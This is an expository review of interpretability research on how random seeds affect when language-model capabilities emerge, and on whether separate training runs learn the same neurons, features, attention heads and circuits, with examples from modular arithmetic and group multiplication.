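Explaining what changes inside a model when one of these capabilities appears requires some background on attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and uses them to take a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. The head's output is SV, where S is the matrix of weights and V holds the information.

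Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had a capability with the one just before it:

1. They ran the test prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, S′.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's pattern with S′, so that its output became S′V. Everything else came from the earlier checkpoint.
3. They repeated this for every head and measured how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.
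4. They took the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced their patterns together.

They excluded heads that had only shifted attention towards the first token, which many heads do regardless of the task.

Replacing the patterns recovered most of the improvement. In the number-copying example, two of the most important heads at first spread their attention almost evenly. Later, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model needed to copy. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that patching just these two heads recovered most of the gain. Across the tasks, patching more heads generally had a larger effect. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already use the right information but could not find it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck.

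The experiment supports this, but two things may exaggerate the result. The heads were chosen because they helped most on one prompt, and their combined effect was then measured on the same prompt, so selection may account for some of the benefit. The patterns from the later checkpoint also depend on everything in the layers below them, so patching them in could also bring in other improvements from the same interval. The experiment shows what a run was missing just before the capability appeared, but it doesn't explain why the capability appeared much earlier with one seed than with another.

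### The limits of a single prompt

Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt in each of these tests because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, which made it harder to measure the effect of model size or identify the heads responsible. They suggest that a model may learn to copy all at once, but learn at different times to recognize when to copy.

All ten of the 410-million-parameter runs solved the original copying prompt, but only seven solved every version tried. This makes it less clear what "having the capability" means, because a run that seems to lack a capability on one prompt might show it on another.

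They also checked whether different prompts relied on the same heads. They took the 16 most important heads for each prompt and divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.23 across the seven runs, against 0.05 for heads chosen at random. The prompts shared 10 of the 16 heads in the run with the most overlap and 2 in the run with the least. So in most runs, different prompts use some of the same heads for copying, but the number varies a lot between runs.

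### Why the right pattern can be hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues built a task with a single correct attention pattern, which ordinary text lacks. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). The three bits differ for each output but stay fixed throughout training. There are 560 possible sets of three for each output, and once the model attends to the right set, the remaining calculation is easy.

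The task is closely related to the sparse parities that Barak and colleagues studied. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. At one drop, two heads suddenly concentrated their attention on the relevant inputs. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias towards the correct inputs to the attention scores, the plateaus disappeared and the models learned the task almost immediately.

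The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs, which is also when there are the most possible sets of inputs. With 16 inputs there are 12,870 sets of eight, and with 32 inputs there are about 600 million sets of 16. With 32 inputs, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* takes this as a sign that training searches among possible patterns. But Barak and colleagues found steady hidden progress on sparse parities, and that progress also slows down as the problem gets harder, so the search need not be blind.

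The length of the input also matters. In a second task, each new cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, according to a rule the model must infer. The pattern is simple, but longer rows prolonged the initial plateau, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the correct attention bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length.

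Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find it. This would explain why larger models acquire capabilities earlier and more reliably. But it can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also widened their models by adding heads, and this made success at counting less likely over a range of sizes. The Pythia results can't isolate the effect of adding heads, because larger Pythia models also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

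Training data can also change the timing. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. The models tended to learn in-context repetition earlier, but they didn't consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study used four seeds and the timing varied so much.

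### Why average scores can still be stable

Van der Wal and colleagues concluded from a set of Pythia training runs that language modelling is largely stable. Baherwani and colleagues found that capabilities arise randomly in those same runs. Both findings can hold if the questions in a benchmark depend on many separate abilities, because differences between runs on individual questions then largely cancel in the benchmark score.

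If each question on a 1,000-question benchmark depends on a separate ability, and a run acquires each ability independently with probability 0.6, the average score across runs is 60% and the standard deviation is only 1.5 percentage points. If the questions depend on just ten such abilities, with 100 questions for each, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is 15 points. If all the questions depend on one ability, 60% of runs score 100% and the rest score zero.

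If a benchmark score varies little between runs, no single ability that appears in only some runs can affect many of the answers. Suppose half of all runs acquire an ability, and it alone decides whether a run answers a share w of the questions correctly. The ability then contributes a standard deviation of w/2 to the score. The ten 7-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, so such an ability could decide at most about 1.6% of the questions, or 19 out of 1,165. But there could be many such abilities, each affecting a few questions.

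Comparing final scores also hides differences in timing. All ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters could complete the string of numbers by the end of training, but they learned to do so at different steps.

The loss is even less informative about a single capability. If an ability reduces the loss from 5 to 1 on one token in 100,000, the average loss falls by only 0.00004. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* points out that Pythia runs of the same size reached similar training losses but differed in what they could do.

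Average scores become unstable across runs when many questions depend on the same uncertain ability. In the Qwen experiment, for example, runs that hadn't learned to answer with a letter failed nearly every MMLU question, so the scores split into two clusters. Something similar could happen in ordinary pretraining if runs learn the lettered format at different times. Madaan and colleagues saw a late jump in MMLU score in a larger model, but a single model can't show whether the timing varies between runs.

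## Whether separate runs learn the same features and attention heads

Two runs that acquire the same capability may still produce it with different internal parts. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks mostly learn the same features and circuits. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) traces the hypothesis to a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, who offered it as speculation.

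The strong form of the hypothesis says that every run of a given configuration learns the same features and components, so almost every feature found in one run should have a probability near 1 of recurring in the next. The weak form says only that runs draw on a common set of features and that chance partly decides which ones each run learns, so the probability only needs to be well above zero. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that it is still unsettled which form holds.

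The answer affects how researchers should spend their time. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if the strong form is roughly true, researchers could compile a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new model in it. Otherwise, months of manual work on one model may reveal little about its retrained copy, and automated methods that can be rerun on every model become more attractive.

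### Three ways to compare two networks

One-to-one matching compares individual units in two networks. Researchers record each unit's activity on many inputs, correlate every unit in one network with every unit in the other, and pair the units to maximize the total correlation.

Subspace matching is more permissive. It counts a unit as matched if a weighted sum of the other network's units can reproduce that unit's activity to within some tolerance. This makes sense because the next layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use a signal spread over several units as easily as one in a single unit.

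Measures of whole representations ignore units altogether and look at whether the same inputs are close together or far apart in both networks. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activity of the two layers, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted. In its simplest form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either layer's activity leaves CKA unchanged.

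These measures can disagree badly. For example, a layer of four units, each tracking one of four independent properties of the input with equal strength, can be compared with three other layers. The tolerance for the subspace match here is an error of half the unit's own size.

| The other layer | Average one-to-one correlation | Share of units with a subspace match | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit mixes all four properties equally (a rotation) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
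| The same four units, but one responds ten times as strongly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Each unit has a correlation of 0.8 with its counterpart and otherwise tracks something the first layer ignores | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the other layer's best reproduction of each unit has an error of 0.6 times the unit's size. This slightly exceeds the tolerance for every unit, so the score is zero. The effect in the first row is more extreme in larger layers. If 64 units each mix 64 properties equally, the one-to-one correlation is only 0.125, even though the two layers contain exactly the same information.

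### Early comparisons of image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. When two of the networks were compared, the correlation between a first-layer unit and its best match in the other network ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Matches were weakest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and that each also learns some rare ones of its own.

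Li and colleagues paired units between networks in two ways. The looser method pairs each unit with its best match, so several units can share a partner. The stricter method gives every unit its own partner. The two usually agreed, but where they differed, the strict pairing was often much worse. The researchers suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, strict pairing matches the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

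Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, emphasized the differences between training runs. Their subspace-matching algorithm starts with all the units in a layer of both networks, removes any unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce, and repeats until there are no more to remove. The score is the share of units left. It was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored high, but these layers have to be somewhat similar because both networks see the same images and learn to give the same labels.

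This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' view that groups of units in different networks span common subspaces. The algorithm's strictness may partly explain the conflict. A unit either passes or fails, as in the last row of the table, and each time one is removed, the other network's units have fewer units to match against. The 2018 paper ends with the question of whether the networks really are so different or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure.

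### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues asked the same question of language models, using five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and looked for its closest counterpart in each of the other runs. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, and the best of so many candidates will correlate fairly well with almost anything. To correct for this, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model, and subtracted the result:

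excess correlation = average over the other runs of (best match among real neurons − best match among randomly mixed neurons).

Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues wonder whether recurring neurons become rarer as models grow, but the Pythia model is close in size to GPT-2 small, so something other than size must also matter.

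The exact percentages mean little, because the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, counted recurring neurons in GPT-2 small at three cutoffs. At step 300,000, 11.3% of neurons recurred with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5, and 2.4% with 0.6. With the 0.5 cutoff, the share had risen from 4.7% at step 100,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that recurred at one checkpoint still did so at the next.

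A neuron with a close counterpart in one other run usually had one in all of them. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues compared its best match in the most similar run with its best match in the least similar run. The difference averaged 0.05 over all neurons and 0.11 over the recurring ones. This suggests that nearly every run learns the same small core of neurons, while the large remainder is specific to each run. If each run instead drew its neurons at random from a common stock, many neurons would match closely in some runs and not in others.

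The core is also easier to understand than the rest. Many of its neurons respond to a single word, to a position in the text, or to a topic such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a recurring neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Core neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one thing. The activity of the other neurons is distributed more like a bell curve, which is what a mixture of many signals would produce.

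The kinds of neuron found at each depth were much more consistent across runs than the individual neurons. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became common past the middle of the network. Close to the output, neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumbered them. A forecaster could therefore predict roughly what kinds of neuron a new run will have at each depth, but could predict few of the individual neurons.

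Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing the recurring neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, whereas silencing all the others barely changed them. This is hard to believe because the others make up about 95% of the neurons, so the result needs an independent check.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

If most neurons respond to mixtures, two runs could learn the same features and spread them over their neurons differently. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. An autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity x of a model that has finished training:

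z = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c.

Here σ sets negative or small values to zero, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activity, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features, and they usually far outnumber the model's dimensions.

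The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two dictionaries of features can differ because the language models differ or only because the autoencoders do. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the autoencoder's contribution by retraining it with different seeds while keeping the language model fixed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between seeds. The dictionaries differed between seeds in three language models, and they differed more for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest entries of z than for an older type that penalizes the total size of z, even when both were equally sparse. They conclude that such a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

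This makes low overlap between two language models hard to interpret. If retraining the autoencoder on the same model gives an overlap of 30%, then a 30% overlap between two runs of the model is not evidence that the models differ. Comparing dictionaries across runs therefore requires the same-model figure for autoencoders of the same kind and size.

Applying a single dictionary to both models avoids the problem. McCann did this in a May 2026 preprint, using nine runs of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and a toy model of about 104,000 parameters. The dictionary worked on a new seed's activity only after a rotation. McCann argues that runs learn the same features up to a rotation, and that the rotation is indistinguishable from a random one. The distance between a random 512-dimensional rotation and no rotation should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99.

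Good reconstruction is fairly weak evidence for this. On the toy model, McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity, and it reconstructed 94 to 98% of the variance, compared with 98 to 99% for another seed's rotated activity. So matching the mean and covariance may be enough for good reconstruction. A more direct test is whether a given feature is active on the same tokens in both models, and by this test the match is much weaker. In the Pythia runs, the average correlation was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation.

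Another of his results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When he compared separately trained dictionaries without rotating anything, a feature's best match had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the intermediate layers. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.04, and the best match among about 4,000 would be around 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from similar random weights and kept much of that arrangement, in which case the match came from the autoencoders and not from the language models. Until someone checks this, the claim that features recur up to a rotation is best treated as a hypothesis about very small models.

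### Attention heads across 1,210 models

Attention heads avoid the rotation problem because an attention pattern is a set of weights on tokens, and the tokens are the same in every run. Bali and colleagues used attention patterns to compare heads across runs in 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models that varied in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they had feed-forward layers, which hold the neurons, and whether they were trained with weight decay. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two were GPT-2 small with and without weight decay, trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

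They scored the stability of a head in one reference run as follows:

1. Give 100 prompts to the reference run and to another run, and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's patterns and those of each head in the same layer of the other run, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these similarities.
4. Repeat for every other run and take the average.

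A score of 1 means that every other run has a head in that layer with the same attention patterns. In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose towards the output. The least stable layer was near the middle in all the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When heads were compared with those in every layer of the other run, the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer.

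Weight decay made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have less stable heads. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (With only two layers, any correlation has to be 1 or −1.)

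They also switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, the heads a researcher would most want to study are among the least likely to recur in another run.

### Does taking the best match inflate the score?

Choosing each head's best match from several candidates inflates the stability score. The size of the effect is unknown because the score has no chance baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues subtracted. If similarities between unrelated heads were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of 8 unrelated heads would score 0.61 on average, and the best of 16 would score 0.66. Bali and colleagues found that scores rose slightly when heads could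 match any layer, which they attributed to the larger number of candidates. The score also lets several heads share one partner, as in the looser pairing used by Li and colleagues.

Cosine similarity adds to the problem because very different attention patterns can score well on short prompts. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another attends evenly to all the tokens so far, the cosine between their patterns is 0.68 for a prompt of 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, and some of that fall would happen even for unrelated heads.

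The inflation probably differs between layers. Heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours in the same model more than heads in the middle did, so almost any candidate would have matched them fairly well. The effect of weight decay is open to a similar doubt, because smaller query weights tend to make attention more even, and two heads that attend evenly have a high cosine similarity whatever else they do. A useful control would be to compare each head with its closest neighbour in its own model. Only similarity between runs above that level would show that a particular head had recurred.

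Other measures partly support the dip in the middle layers. Li and colleagues also found that matches in their image classifiers were weakest in the convolutional layers between the first and the last. In GPT-2 small, the recurring neurons that Nandan and colleagues followed were least likely to keep recurring in the layers just before the middle. A head's score of 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself, but middle layers probably do vary more between runs than the first layer.

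Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, which all the layers share, was much more consistent across runs than the heads. They measured the heads with cosine similarity and the residual stream with a version of CKA, which rotations don't affect, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. McCann argues that runs use the same information in rotated form. If so, CKA would be high even though no direction in one run's stream represents the same thing in another's.

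### The case for convergence

The most ambitious claim of agreement covers models with different architectures and trained on different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world. On this view, pictures and texts are different projections of the same events, so good enough models of either will recover the same structure.

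"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to reach a good shared solution. Networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. None of these arguments depends on the random seed, so they should apply at least as strongly to repeated runs of one configuration as to different models.

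For their main measure, Huh and colleagues found each item's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and calculated the share of neighbours the models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models about which items were similar. The highest scores were about 0.16, where 1 would be full agreement. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours among a thousand items, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

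Whether larger models converge more across repeated runs depends on what one compares. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, and Vyas and colleagues found that the similarity structure of each layer converged as networks got wider. But Bali and colleagues found less stable attention heads in deeper models, and recurring neurons were rarer in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. These findings are compatible because convergence in the sense of Huh and colleagues concerns which inputs a model treats as similar. A network can keep that structure while dividing the computation among its units quite differently, as Saxe and colleagues showed in deep linear networks.

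A small study of language models found agreement of this broader kind. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads from four seeds. They slightly perturbed each head's weights and measured how the loss on each of many tokens in context changed relative to the overall loss. This gave each token 16 values, one per head, which they used to place the tokens on a two-dimensional map. Tokens of the same type, such as word endings, numbers, or repeats of an earlier phrase, gathered in the same regions of the map for all four seeds, and the maps developed similarly during training.

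The comparison between seeds was mostly visual. In the main run, about 95% of the variation lay along a single direction, which roughly reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or oppose a token. Maps that share one dominant direction will look alike even if their finer structure differs. The similarity therefore suggests that the seeds organized the same types of text in much the same way, but it doesn't show that particular heads had the same function.

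## Whether separate runs learn the same circuits and algorithms

Two runs could produce networks that carry out the same procedure with different heads and neurons. Researchers can check this most easily on a task so small that they can write down every step of the trained network's calculation. The standard example is modular addition, which is how hours add on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1).

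### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. In some of these networks, the learned input vectors for the numbers 0 to 58 lay on circles, with number t at an angle of 2πkt/59 for some whole number k. Networks with the same kind of circle used different methods to add.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, measuring from the 12, the 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and the 1 is at 30°. A network stores each position as a pair of coordinates (the cosine and sine of the angle), so to add angles it has to multiply coordinates:

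cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

If 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), this gives (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(a + b − c), where c is the answer's angle. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions instead. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15° and only 0.26 from the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer owns two opposite slices of the disc. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the answer, here 30°. A network can do this roughly without any multiplication. If the midpoint is (x, y), the two quantities

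|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

are approximately the coordinates of a point at twice the angle. In this case they are 0.18 and 0.09, which puts the point at 27°, closer to the 1 than to any other number.

The pizza algorithm does poorly on pairs of opposite numbers. On a clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give very weak scores. Networks compensate with several circles that have different values of k, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle isn't on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles did for 91.4%.

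Researchers can also use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart by their outputs. The pizza algorithm multiplies the right answer's score by |cos((a − b)/2)|, so the score depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which isn't the case for the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues left one circle in place in a pizza network, the formula with this factor explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

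Which algorithm a run learns depends heavily on the network's configuration. Attention can multiply quantities from different tokens, while the feed-forward layers easily produce absolute values. Zhong and colleagues blended each head's attention pattern with a constant pattern and trained networks across the whole range of proportions. As the share of real attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from learning the pizza algorithm to learning the clock. The switch came at a higher share of attention in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the feed-forward layers more than it helps attention.

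Zhong and colleagues say that changing the starting weights can also change the algorithm. But they chose a new attention share at random for each run, so the experiment doesn't show how often two seeds at the same setting would produce different algorithms. Near the switch between algorithms, a single network may also combine both, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Most of the networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, had input vectors on circles by the paper's strict test. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work to analyze. Networks with these arrangements also reached perfect accuracy on sums they had not seen.

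The clock and the pizza may be two versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which combines several coarse clues to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, each neuron in one group responds most strongly to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart, so a neuron that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups leaves only one. A clock network shows the same pattern. On this account, clock and pizza runs learn the same overall strategy but carry it out with different formulas.

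### One family, different members

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs according to a few fixed rules. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where doing one rearrangement and then another gives a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of several groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

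The algorithm relies on representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Given elements a and b, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

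For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations. The total is 2cos(a + b − c), with each number written as an angle, and the procedure reduces to the clock algorithm. Each value of k gives a different representation.

Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations, and a network can use any combination that tells the group's elements apart. Chughtai and colleagues report that their networks learned this algorithm consistently across groups and architectures. But which representations a network used, how many, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed and training settings. They take these results as evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form.

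The network studied most closely learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, and it relied almost entirely on two of the six non-trivial representations. Together, these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and deleting the remainder did not change the loss. One, called sign, records whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the network had learned it by around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The other, called standard, uses 4 × 4 matrices and appeared only around epoch 50,000.

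If this account is right, a forecaster can list all the possible representations before training starts but can't say which ones a given run will learn. For addition modulo 59 there are 29 different circles, because frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images. There are 3,654 possible sets of three circles, so if each run learned a random set of three, two runs would almost never learn the same one. Some representations may well be more likely than others, which could improve the forecast.

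In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup for rearrangements of five and six objects but reached a different conclusion about what the networks compute. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a simple fact about a rearrangement. On their reading, the networks track facts such as where one object goes and never multiply matrices.

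In one of their examples, the first rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to some place j, and the second moves the object in some place i to place 1. If i = j, the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. The neuron assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the five possible values of i, assigns the same numbers with the opposite sign to the values of j, and adds the two. The sum is zero exactly when i = j. A neuron of this type also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell the two cases apart. There are 25 such facts about where an object starts and ends, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the rearrangement.

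It is hard to tell these two readings apart from the output scores alone. Any function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a combination of a constant and the entries of the standard representation's matrices. A network that worked as Stander and colleagues describe would therefore produce outputs that look like those of a network using the standard representation. Both research teams also altered the networks internally, and each reported that the results supported its own reading. Stander and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even for a one-layer network on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

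The dispute matters less for repeated runs, because on either reading group theory describes the family of possible circuits in advance. Some of these circuits may be almost certain to appear. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons devoted to whether the answer is an even or odd rearrangement.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every solution a language model could learn, so researchers look for circuits, the components that carry out one narrow behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman, 2024) compared circuits across checkpoints and sizes of the Pythia models. Biderman and colleagues cite it for a mechanism that persisted while its components changed. Neither comparison is equivalent to changing only the seed, because checkpoints of one run share a training history and models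 of different sizes have different configurations.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared runs with different seeds. They used interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's activity on one input into its processing of another. They first tested 30 small recurrent networks that had learned to report whether the bits read so far contain an odd number of 1s. Each network read one bit at a time and carried forward the activity of its six hidden units.

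Suppose a network reads 110, which has an even number of 1s, and separately reads 100, which has an odd number. The experimenter copies the activity of some hidden units from the second reading into the first, and the network then reads 010. The correct answer for the full sequence, 110010, is odd because it has three 1s. If the network instead outputs even, the correct answer for 100010, the copied units carried the information about whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

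For a set of units S, let μ(S) be the share of such swaps that succeed. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more often than some threshold τ:

M = min{|S| : μ(S) > τ}.

All 30 networks solved the task perfectly. With a threshold of 0.9, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Two networks picked at random would need the same number about half the time. The search covered all 64 sets of units on all 512 combinations of inputs, so the differences don't come from an imperfect search.

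He and colleagues then tested five of Stanford's repeated runs of the smaller GPT-2 on the earlier task of working out whether Mary or John receives something. The two sentences in each pair differed only in who does the giving, so they had different right answers. The researchers copied the output of a set of attention heads at the last token from one sentence to the other, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other name. Without intervention, all five models preferred the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

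| Seed | Success with the best single head | Best pair | Best three | Layers of the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8 and 10 |
| 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8 and 10 |
| 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8 and 10 |
| 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8 and 10 |
| 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8 and 9 |

At a threshold of 0.9, all five models need two heads. At 0.95, seeds 49 and 343 need three and the others still need two. At 0.98, all five would need three. The best pair of heads does work somewhat better in some runs than in others, but counting whole heads makes a difference of a few percentage points look like a difference in design. The agreement at 0.9 also depends slightly on chance. He and colleagues used 2,048 pairs of sentences, so a success rate of 0.905 has a standard error of about 0.006, and a different sample could have put seed 343 below 0.9.

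Circuit size can also change within a run. For seed 21, the best pair's success rate was 0.958 at step 200,000, between 0.937 and 0.944 at the next three checkpoints, and 0.963 at the end of training. With a threshold of 0.95, the circuit size therefore went from two to three and back to two, while accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. Part of the spread between seeds may come from where each run was in such a fluctuation when it stopped.

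The layers agree across runs much better than one might expect, given that individual heads in the middle layers were the least stable in Bali and colleagues' comparison. In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passes the 0.9 threshold, and that pair always includes a head in layer 8 (counting from 0) and a head one or two layers later. Two heads picked at random would include one from layer 8 only 16% of the time. However, He and colleagues swapped activity only at the last token, so the pair is just the end of a longer chain, and runs could differ in how they prepare the information at earlier tokens.

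OpenAI's GPT-2 small needs three heads on the same task, and its best pair succeeds only 47% of the time. This difference is larger than any among the seeds, but it can't be attributed to seed alone, because the Stanford models also use a different training recipe and scale their attention differently. Model size doesn't reliably predict the number of heads needed either. In a separate test on recalling capital cities, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each needed three.

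### One model, many circuits

He and colleagues could check every pair of heads because there are only about ten thousand pairs. Possible circuits that specify the connections between components are far too numerous to check one by one, so researchers use search algorithms. These algorithms can return different circuits for the same trained model, so comparing the circuits found in two models is risky.

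ACDC, a widely used algorithm for finding circuits, starts with all the connections in a model and repeatedly removes those that matter least to the behaviour. Suppose two attention heads pass on the same information, and either is enough. The algorithm removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still does the job. The second head is then essential and stays, so which of the two ends up in the final circuit is more or less arbitrary. Two runs of the algorithm on one model could therefore suggest two different mechanisms when the model has a single mechanism with a redundant head.

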